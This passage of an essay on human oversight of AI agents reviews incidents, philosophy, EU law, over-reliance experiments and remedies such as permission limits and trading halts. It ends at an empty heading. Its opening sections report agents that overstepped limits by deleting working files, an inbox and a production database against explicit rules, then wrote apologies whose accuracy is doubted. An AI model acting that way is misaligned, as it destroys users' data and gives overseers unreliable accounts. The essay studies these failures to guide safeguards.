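According to InternetUA, the developer was working on software that analysed historical data on stock options and had given Claude Code 11 related tasks. The first ten went well. In the last one, Claude Code had to rebuild a test copy of the project, which contained 614 folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. According to the French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written its own clean-up script, and the script failed to recognise the pointers. It followed them and deleted the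 working files.

The project's Git records still listed thousands of file names but no longer held the files' contents. Reddit users suggested recovery software and a Windows feature that keeps older copies of files, but InternetUA reports no recovery.

Ten successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, even if they feel reassuring. An agent that fails on a quarter of its tasks still has about a 6% chance of completing ten without a failure (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). That calculation assumes that the tasks are alike, but here, as with Yue's inbox, the agent failed when it met something that might not have come up before, in this case folders that pointed somewhere else.

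### Apologies and confessions

All three agents wrote messages admitting fault. According to Particle.news, screenshots show OpenClaw apologizing and acknowledging that it had broken Yue's instructions. In the September case, the agent told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. The headline of *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes this as an apology. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote, "I violated every principle I was given".

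A language model can write a fluent explanation of its actions whether or not the explanation is true, so that reply may not be the confession Crane presents it as, with "the agent on the record". Crane could check parts of the reply against the agent's log, such as whether the agent had read Railway's documentation first, but a log cannot confirm the agent's claim that it had "guessed".

The message in the September case was more useful, because the agent reported the damage before the developer found it. The report came too late to save the files, but an early report can prevent further harm, for example by stopping someone from building on broken work.

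An apology may also restore unwarranted trust in the agent. When a colleague apologizes, people may reasonably expect more care next time. But an agent may have no memory of the incident in its next session, so it is just as likely to repeat the mistake unless somebody changes its instructions or access. Whether apologies make people check less is an open question. Researchers could test this by giving some people an apology and others a plain error report after the same failure, then planting another mistake in the next task.

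### What incident reports leave out

People who lose data to an agent may not know what caused the loss. One user blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping unsaved changes to a project, then traced the fault to a tool they had built. In the September case, outsiders cannot examine the developer's computer to check what happened.

News outlets also choose which losses to report. They would probably cover an AI safety specialist whose agent ignored her and deleted 200 emails, but not an accountant who lost as many. All three cases involve sudden deletions, which users notice, whereas slow or silent errors may never make the news.

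As with accident reports, nobody knows how many similar tasks ended well. At least two of the three cases involved Claude models, but this could be because many people use them for coding. Anthropic's logs include the uneventful sessions, but Anthropic decides what to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. The logs also don't record harm that users discover later or never report. Companies could provide some of the missing information by publishing the number of serious losses users report and the total number of sessions.

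### Did human-likeness cause any of these losses?

No incident shows that an agent's human-like manner caused the loss. Yue trusted OpenClaw after weeks of good results, and the developer in the September case had just seen ten tasks go well. Crane stressed that PocketOS had paid for the most capable model and given it explicit safety rules. Their trust rested mostly on beliefs about performance, and a tool with the same record but no personality could have inspired it too.

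A company could test whether human-likeness matters by randomly giving some users a version of its agent with a name, a warm tone and first-person messages, and others a plain version that does the same work. Over several months, it could compare how soon people turn off approval prompts and how often they let the agent work on data they cannot replace. It could also show both groups the same harmless imitation of a dangerous command and count how many people reject it. Recording whether people type a message or use the stop control when they try to stop the agent would test one possible explanation of Yue's delay.

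Such an experiment would need about 1,000 people in each group, roughly twice as many in total as Anthropic tested. If 14% of people with the plain version rejected the dangerous command, about the same share as Anthropic's testers, groups of that size would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10% with the human-like version. A company with millions of users could run the experiment far more easily than a university.

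## What philosophers and laws require of human control

Philosophers and lawmakers have worked on how much control people should have over AI agents and who should answer for the harm when people fail to stop them. Experiments can measure how often people fail, but they can't settle these questions. Much of the philosophical and legal work concerns "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons.

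### From weapons to AI in general

Once launched, an autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without further human intervention. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) summarize the main objections in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Critics doubt that such weapons can tell civilians from combatants, and some think it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies. Critics also fear a responsibility gap, meaning that if a weapon kills civilians by mistake, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. The campaign group Article 36 therefore argued that humans must stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them.

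Many governments and scholars accepted the principle of meaningful human control, but engineers could do little with it because nobody had defined "meaningful". Human involvement alone is a weak requirement, because someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is involved in every attack without making any decisions.

To define control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action when the process behind their decision responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia may know that they should go outside to help somebody but be unable to, so their behaviour doesn't respond to a reason they recognize. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to people and machines that act together and arrived at two conditions, tracking and tracing. They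 also apply these conditions outside the military, for example to self-driving cars.

### Tracking: responding to human reasons

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. It must behave differently when those reasons or facts are different, so doing the right thing by luck isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

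The coding agent that deleted 48,000 working files seems to have failed in a similar way. It was supposed to delete disposable copies, but it deleted whatever files it could reach from the test folder. Those are usually disposable copies, but this time they included working files.

The relevant reasons need not be the operator's. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that society has chosen, even if its passenger is in a hurry. A system that tracks human reasons can still behave badly. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, which is why the commander is guilty.

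### Tracing: a person who understands and can answer for the system

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say there is a responsibility gap, even though everyone means well. The PocketOS deletion looks similar. Jer Crane answered to his customers but didn't know that his access key allowed deletions. The cloud provider knew what its keys allowed but presumably didn't know where Crane had left one.

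A government can't close such a gap just by naming somebody responsible. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act, so a court may struggle to convict a person who had none of these.

### Why neither condition requires split-second intervention

People can be responsible for something they could not prevent at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to pilots. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, although they can override it. Their main duty is to check beforehand that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. No pilot can inspect everything, so responsibility may trace back to a mechanic or an engineer. Designers also have a duty to make such checks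 possible.

An automatic response can therefore satisfy the tracking condition, and what someone understood months earlier can satisfy the tracing condition. In the debate over weapons, Peter Asaro disagrees, arguing that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons.

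Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can come well before the action, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether it can operate lawfully in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off at once. A rule requiring commanders to consider all this doesn't ensure that they can. The same doubt applies to a small company that gives a coding agent access to its servers.

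A company can't test its agent against this account until somebody decides which reasons are relevant and how reliably the agent must respond to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the answers depend on the setting. For example, they expect a robot in health care to be more sensitive to a user's distress than one in a shop, but they give no threshold for either.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

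*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and derives four conditions that an individual overseer must meet. The table applies them to a person supervising a system that can do all its harm in nine seconds, as the PocketOS agent did.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | With nine seconds |
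|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would prevent the harm | A stop button helps only if it takes effect before the harm is complete |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to see the risk and choose that action | The overseer has to notice and understand the fault within a few seconds |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on the action and carry it out | Attention must not lapse, even if faults are months apart |
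| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | Possible at any speed, but the overseer may also want the job done quickly |

Suppose the harm becomes irreversible after nine seconds. After looking at the screen, the overseer needs five seconds to understand the fault and press the button, and the system takes one more to halt, so they must look within three seconds of the start. If they glance at the screen once a minute, they have a 5% chance of looking in time (3 ÷ 60). A more suspicious overseer who looks every ten seconds still has only a 30% chance. Constant watching would work, but people can't keep it up. Sterz and colleagues make the same point about overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which could be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

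Speed alone doesn't rule out effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when a worker sees a factory robot about to injure somebody and hits the stop button by reflex. But that worker is already watching, understands the danger at once and has a button that works. They call a button that does nothing, or works too late, a pseudo-option.

These conditions also affect who is to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An overseer who could not have understood the fault in time is therefore not responsible for failing to stop it, even if the job description assigned them that task. They may still share responsibility for an earlier choice, such as giving an agent access to the only backups.

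Overseers' own feelings seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than people who had such a choice. These findings are evidence about feelings of responsibility, which can differ from actual responsibility.

### Capable people and workable interventions

An overseer may fail because of their own limits or because no useful action is available. In their 2026 framework, Gaube and colleagues treat the first as a problem of oversight capability and the second as a problem of intervention feasibility. Capability covers the person's authority, skills, willingness to act, understanding of the situation and coordination with others. Feasibility covers whether any action would deal with the risk, and how much time, effort, money and disruption it would involve.

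The distinction helps identify the remedy. Summer Yue had the authority to stop the agent that was deleting her email, knew she should stop it, and tried. She was capable, but she could not feasibly stop it from her phone, so training her would not have helped. Knight Capital's technicians, by contrast, could have disconnected their trading router but had no rule on when to do so.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template that organizations fill in to record who monitors what, and who may intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other. The trials suggest that the template can expose gaps in a written oversight plan, but they did not test whether using it reduces harm.

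Human intervention may not be feasible in some systems. Gaube and colleagues note that real-time oversight may be impossible where many AI agents interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into law. Its AI Act places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those for use in the courts or in deciding who gets access to education. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, which puts a high-risk system on the market, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. "As appropriate and proportionate", these must enable overseers to:

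- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

When a system uses faces or other physical traits to identify people at a distance, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control.

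Sterz and colleagues compared a near-final version of Article 14 with their own conditions. The powers to override and stop a system correspond to causal power, and the duties on understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, since the law regulates what people do rather than what they want. Sterz and colleagues also found the requirements uneven. Article 14 names a stop button but is vague about what it means to understand a system. It singles out automation bias but not exhaustion or lack of motivation, and mentions the system's output but not its input, though an overseer may need to understand both.

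Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, because a programmer who knows that people trust coding agents too much may still not know which test would expose a hidden defect. Article 14 does not distinguish between over-reliance on friendly assistants and on silent ones, and human-like chatbots are covered by other rules.

Article 14 sets no response time either, so a provider could fit a working stop button to a system that does all its harm in nine seconds. Courts would have to decide whether people could "effectively" oversee that system, and a judge who used Sterz and colleagues' conditions would probably decide that people could not.

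Many AI agents may fall outside Article 14. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that tidies a developer's files or a manager's inbox probably isn't high-risk. They also argue that the Act's oversight duties suit agents poorly, because people use agents to avoid supervising each step.

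### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late.

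Systems on the market before those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament and Council also let companies keep selling new units of an unchanged model. A company could therefore launch a stand-alone system in November 2027 and go on selling it to private customers without ever meeting Article 14, as long as it did not change the design. Keeping the design unchanged may be hard, because companies update AI products often.

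### Is human oversight an indispensable safeguard?

Supporters of mandatory oversight argue that no technical safeguard removes every risk, and that people can recognize unusual cases or unfair results that the designers did not foresee. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which human operators caught errors made by automated systems. The crew who saved the Boeing 737 MAX on the flight before the Lion Air crash are another example.

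Correcting some errors doesn't show that oversight helps on balance, because overseers also reverse correct decisions. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. An overseer who corrects 40 of those errors but reverses 5% of the 900 correct decisions removes 40 errors and adds 45. The system is then slightly less accurate, although oversight could still be worthwhile if the errors it removed were much more harmful than those it added.

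Better design can improve this balance. Sterz and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the system produces a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system proceeds without a person; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people and systems together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set. This supports human oversight of selected decisions, but not a general rule that a person must approve every decision.

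### Does it give false security and shift blame?

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) is the best-known criticism of such rules. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring oversight may then make a flawed system look acceptable. Green would shift the burden of proof to institutions, which would have to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

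The overseer may also take the blame for an accident they had little power to prevent. In *Moral crumple zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, because blaming the operator protects the system and the company behind it. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that overseers can become scapegoats for designers and organizations.

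The accident investigations only partly support this. Investigators listed the driver, who had been drinking, first among the causes of the Philadelphia crash, but in the Knight Capital case the regulator penalized the company rather than its technicians.

Sterz and colleagues reply that bad oversight is a reason to specify what good oversight needs before dismissing it. Their conditions can also protect an overseer from unfair blame by showing that the person lacked the power or knowledge to act. They caution that legal definitions of responsibility differ, so this protection is moral rather than legal. Holding overseers to account may make them more attentive, but if they have to write a report for every override, they may let a doubtful decision stand.

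Green's demand for evidence still stands after these replies. It does not depend on oversight always failing, and institutions could meet it by planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch. If a company's staff rejected dangerous commands as rarely as the testers did in Anthropic's coding study, the company could hardly present staff approval as its main safeguard.

### Should control come beforehand?

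If people can't intervene in time, designers can limit what the system is able to do or change its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if it had a separate lane. This would not require a cleverer vehicle or a more alert passenger. Likewise, an agent is safer if it can't access the backups.

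One objection is that limits work only against dangers that somebody foresaw. Circumstances can also change after a person approves a plan, which is why Asaro wants a decision close to the attack. If civilians reach a target an hour after the commander approves the strike, the approval no longer reflects the facts. Supporters of prior control can answer that a weapon unable to respond to such a change fails the tracking condition and should not be used where civilians might appear. This answer is sound, but it would rule out many uses of such weapons.

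Automatic protections can also be faulty. On the 737 MAX, software automatically lowered the nose in response to an apparent danger, and the pilots needed the power to overrule it. Control through design therefore still depends on human judgement, though it moves much of that judgement to designers and testers. They usually have more time than an operator, but they can also be overconfident, as Knight's compliance staff were when they approved the firm's safeguards.

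How much to rely on each kind of control depends largely on how much time a person has to intervene. A person who reviews a university's rejection of an applicant may have days to consider facts that the software missed. When a harm takes nine seconds, nobody has that chance unless the designers add time, for example by holding every deletion for 48 hours so that a person can cancel it.

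## Remedies and how they have been tested

Some remedies put limits on the machine. A 48-hour hold on deletions, for example, gives people time to step in however much they trust the agent. Other remedies try to make people trust an assistant less or check it better, so that they notice faults sooner. Researchers have tested these mostly in short experiments with planted errors. The case for limits on the machine rests more on arithmetic, incident records and evidence from stock markets, where researchers can't run controlled trials of crashes.

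### Having the assistant admit doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight questions. One of these groups saw answers with no expression of doubt. For the other two, half of the answers opened with doubt, expressed in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems").

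| Version | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal doubt produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people who saw plain answers were right 33% of the time, against 65% for people without the AI. People in the first-person group were right 52% of the time when a wrong answer came with doubt, so the remedy left much of the over-reliance in place. When a wrong answer came without doubt, they were right 44% of the time, still more often than people who saw only plain answers, possibly because hearing the assistant hesitate on some questions made them warier on all of them.

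The researchers assigned the doubt at random, so it carried no information about which answers were wrong. An assistant that expressed doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong should help more. But language models are often overconfident, and people respond strongly to wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". People are therefore more likely to rely on a wrong answer if the assistant sounds certain.

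People's willingness to use the system also fell, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, when it expressed doubt in the first person, but not when the doubt was impersonal. One participant called the system "very non-committal". A company that wants people to use its system carefully but also to keep using it therefore has a reason to choose the weaker, impersonal wording.

### Removing "I" and reducing warmth

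Removing the word "I" from an assistant's responses might reduce over-trust, since the word raised accuracy ratings in one context in Cohn and colleagues' experiment. However, Kim and colleagues' results tentatively suggest that "I" may also make warnings more effective, though expressions of doubt with and without "I" did not differ significantly in their effect on participants' accuracy. Kim and colleagues say designers may want to avoid first-person expressions of confidence. An assistant could then say "I'm not sure" but never "I'm sure", a combination their experiment did not include.

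The evidence for making assistants less warm is also mixed. People accepted fewer wrong quiz answers from a neutral chatbot than from a warm one, and training models to be warm made them less accurate. But the plainest assistant in the flood-barrier experiment was the most persuasive. A plain manner may remove one reason to believe a wrong answer but also make the answer look more professional.

### Legal reminders that a chatbot is not human

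China's rules on human-like chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026. Companies must remind users after more than two hours of continuous use and show a pop-up when they detect signs of dependency, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The rules also forbid content that flatters users excessively or encourages emotional dependence, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. The ban on flattery may matter more than the reminders, given how much participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted AI that flattered them. Companies must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

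The California Legislature's *California SB 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. At least every three hours, companies must tell users they know to be minors to take a break and remind them that the chatbot is not human. An earlier version of the bill required these reminders for all users, but the Legislature's analysis records that lawmakers removed that requirement. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. A bill to strengthen the law, SB 300, went to a committee hearing in January 2026, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

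Neither law targets the assistants most likely to delete a database. China's excludes work assistants, customer service and educational tools if they do not involve sustained emotional interaction. California's excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, research or productivity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*.

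No published trial appears to show that either country's reminders reduce reliance on wrong answers. There are reasons to doubt that they do. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, and everyone in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking to a chatbot, yet most of those asked still found it human-like. Even if a reminder lowers trust, it also doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Reminders may still interrupt long sessions and discourage emotional dependence, which were lawmakers' main aims.

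### Why designers keep human-like cues

*How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups in which 30 American technology workers discussed human-like AI. One content manager found a chatbot intuitive because "it just answers like a person", but said that this also made errors harder to detect. The manager also liked being able to revise something in small steps, as people do with each other. A worker in user-experience design pointed to the move from keywords to ordinary phrases.

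These benefits come from the same fluent conversation that can make errors hard to see, so a designer can't simply remove the harmful part. Conversation can also widen access. People who can't see a screen can speak to an assistant, and people who don't know a program's commands can describe what they want.

Companies also have commercial reasons not to make their assistants plainer. Díaz and colleagues cite research linking conversational cues in chatbots to emotional connection and greater intention to buy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more inclined to return to the chatbot that flattered them. If only one company makes its assistant plainer, it may lose customers to its competitors.

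The focus groups took place in late 2023, before AI agents were common, and they recorded workers' beliefs about human-like cues without measuring the cues' effects. They do show why voluntary restraint is hard to organize. Participants used "human-like" to mean different things, including natural language, humour and typical comma errors. One engineer asked how anyone could write guidelines without first defining "what it is to be human". A rule about particular features, such as first-person claims of certainty, would be easier to follow and to test.

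### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach changes when the assistant's advice appears, rather than the assistant itself. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified the ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals.

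Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt the habit of accepting an answer without thinking.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time. Forcing designs cut this to 48% and raised the share of people who identified the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. Among people with no AI, 49% identified the right ingredient on the same meals.

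Across all the meals, however, people identified the right ingredient about as often when they were forced to think (57% of the time) as when they were not (56%). If the AI is wrong on a quarter of meals, these averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. The remedy seems to have made people less willing to follow the AI in general, and only a little better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. This trade-off is worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

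The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

#### Why users disliked it

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64) but no more difficult. Their ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were slightly but not significantly lower. A stronger sign of a trade-off is that people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. Users notice an extra step each time, but they may never notice the mistakes it prevents.

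The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, at least on the full task of choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while that of the others rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups improved about equally at the easier step of identifying the ingredient.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer doesn't suit every task. Someone who asks a coding agent for a program doesn't want to write it themselves first. But before reading the agent's plan, they could list the folders it should change, then compare the list with the plan. A required wait is easier to add, but waiting 30 seconds at each of 100 approval prompts an hour would take up 50 minutes of that hour.

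### Displays that help people find an agent's errors

Agents often produce long logs of their actions, which few people want to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to present this information. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who checked the work of a web-browsing agent.

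In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. People recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked "reasonable", and a flowchart draws attention to the process. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed for each kind of summary.

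For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the agent's log and screenshots. Participants judged about 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary log, a difference of two answers out of the 48 judged with each. People who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary log, but this difference could also be due to chance.

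People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display than with the ordinary log, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The new display put a green tick beside a requirement if the agent's log listed it as met, even when it had not been. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

A list of assumptions still seems promising, because it shows where the agent guessed. "Youth price not found, so estimated" would have given the aquarium users something specific to check. But the researchers wrote the checklists by hand. A commercial version would need software that can detect its own assumptions, even when nothing marks them as unusual.

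### Protecting the overseer's skills

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better displays will not be enough, because working with agents erodes the attention and judgement that overseers need. They also describe a feedback loop in which tired users approve summaries that are easy to skim, the developer treats those approvals as signs of success and trains the agent on them, and the next version writes summaries that are even easier to skim.

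Much of the research the position paper cites is about people who use AI to think for them, for example to write essays, and not people who review an agent's work. Someone who reviews code carefully all day still practises some of the relevant skills, so the argument applies best to people who stop doing the work and only glance at the results.

The paper collects many remedies, such as enforced breaks, rotating staff between tasks, regular practice without AI, and making sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the work. Most come from research on other kinds of automation, so their effect on people supervising AI agents is largely unknown. Two are the paper's own proposals, which it does not test. One would track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

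Even if these two measures worked, they would only detect poor oversight, not improve it. They also involve monitoring employees, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could reuse the data to judge performance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company counts questions can ask pointless ones.

Planted errors, which the paper also recommends, measure oversight more directly. They may also improve it, since people miss fewer faults when faults are more common. But a company needs many of them to learn much. If it plants one a week and a reviewer catches half, a year's results have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to detect a modest decline in one person. A large team would produce enough results to be useful.

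### Limiting what the agent can do

Limits on the machine work even when the user trusts it completely. The table gives the cost and main weakness of five of them.

| Remedy | How it limits harm | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on spending or quantity | Blocks any action that would exceed a set total | Interrupts large legitimate jobs | A single request can do enormous damage |
| Rate limit | Slows the agent so that people have time to respond | Slows good work too | Only delays the harm if nobody is watching |
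| Narrow permissions | Keep the agent away from anything the task doesn't need | Somebody has to set them for each task | People misjudge what an access key allows |
| Delay before an irreversible action | Gives people a chance to cancel | Users have to wait | Somebody has to look before the delay ends |
| Separate stop control | Ends the program or withdraws its access | May leave work half finished | Cannot recall commands already carried out |

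Software outside the language model has to enforce these limits. An instruction such as "never delete customer data" is only more text for the model to process, and PocketOS lost its database despite explicit safety rules.

Financial firms use a version of the cap called a pre-trade limit. Before an order goes to the exchange, a computer adds its value to the firm's existing position and rejects the order if the total is too high. The greatest possible loss then depends on the limit, not on how quickly anyone reacts. The check has to run between the trading program and the exchange, and Knight Capital had no limit at that point.

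A rate limit is harder to set, because a lower limit reduces the damage before a person can intervene but also slows legitimate work. At the speed of the agent that deleted 48,000 files, a person who needs 20 seconds to stop it loses about 9,300. A limit of 100 files a second would reduce the loss to 2,000, but a legitimate job of deleting 7,300 files would take 73 seconds instead of 16. A limit of ten a minute would reduce the loss to about three files, but the same job would take more than 12 hours, and the user would probably switch the limit off.

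A stop control must not depend on the assistant understanding a message. Summer Yue's did, so she had to run to her computer. Ending the program, cutting its network connection and cancelling its access keys all work without any response from the assistant. Users should be able to do each of these from wherever they supervise the assistant, including from a phone.

Designers can also make stopping the default. Many trains brake automatically unless the driver regularly presses a pedal or button. An agent could likewise lose its access every ten minutes unless its user renewed it. This would protect a user who had stepped away, but not one who pressed "renew" by reflex.

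### How a trading halt works

Stock exchanges have long experience of machines that stop other machines. After the flash crash of 2010, American exchanges adopted a system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which handles a sudden fall in a share's price as follows:

1. Computers calculate the share's average price over the previous five minutes. Suppose it is $100.
2. They set a band around that price. For most large companies the band is 5% for most of the day, so trades may take place only between $95 and $105.
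3. If the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to $95, and no buyer takes up those offers, a 15-second countdown begins.
4. If buyers take up the offers at $95 or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, trading continues.
5. Otherwise trading in that share stops for at least five minutes. Traders can enter and cancel orders during the halt, and an auction then sets a new price.

Nobody has to notice or diagnose the fall. The 15-second countdown filters out brief gaps in the market, and people have time to think only after the danger has been contained.

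A separate rule covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading in shares stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. (The first two halts don't apply near the end of the day.)

#### What halts do to markets

The main side effect of a halt is that it can help cause the event it is meant to prevent. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a theoretical model that traders who fear being locked in may sell early as the price nears the limit, which pushes the price closer to it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

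In January 2016, for example, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on the first day. It reached them again three days later, when trading lasted less than half an hour in total, and regulators then suspended the rule. The two limits were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry. Share prices were also falling for other reasons, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the selling the rule caused. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, finds a magnet effect in a more detailed model, along with greater volatility as the market nears the limit.

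The American evidence is more favourable. Market-wide halts took effect on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and helped to calm the market. However, its members had helped to run the system they were judging, and nobody knows what prices would have done without the halts. The halts gave people time but did not remove their reasons for selling, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

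Halting one part of a system can also disrupt other parts that depend on it. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders value a fund by the shares it owns, which was difficult when some of those shares were not trading. Some funds briefly sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

The lessons from trading halts apply only partly to AI agents. An agent has no savings to rescue before a halt, but its users might split a large job into smaller ones to stay below a limit. If several agents share a task, pausing one could leave the others working with outdated information. The biggest difference is that a market's warning sign, a falling price, is easy to measure, whereas an agent's harmful deletion can look exactly like a useful one.

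### Making damage recoverable

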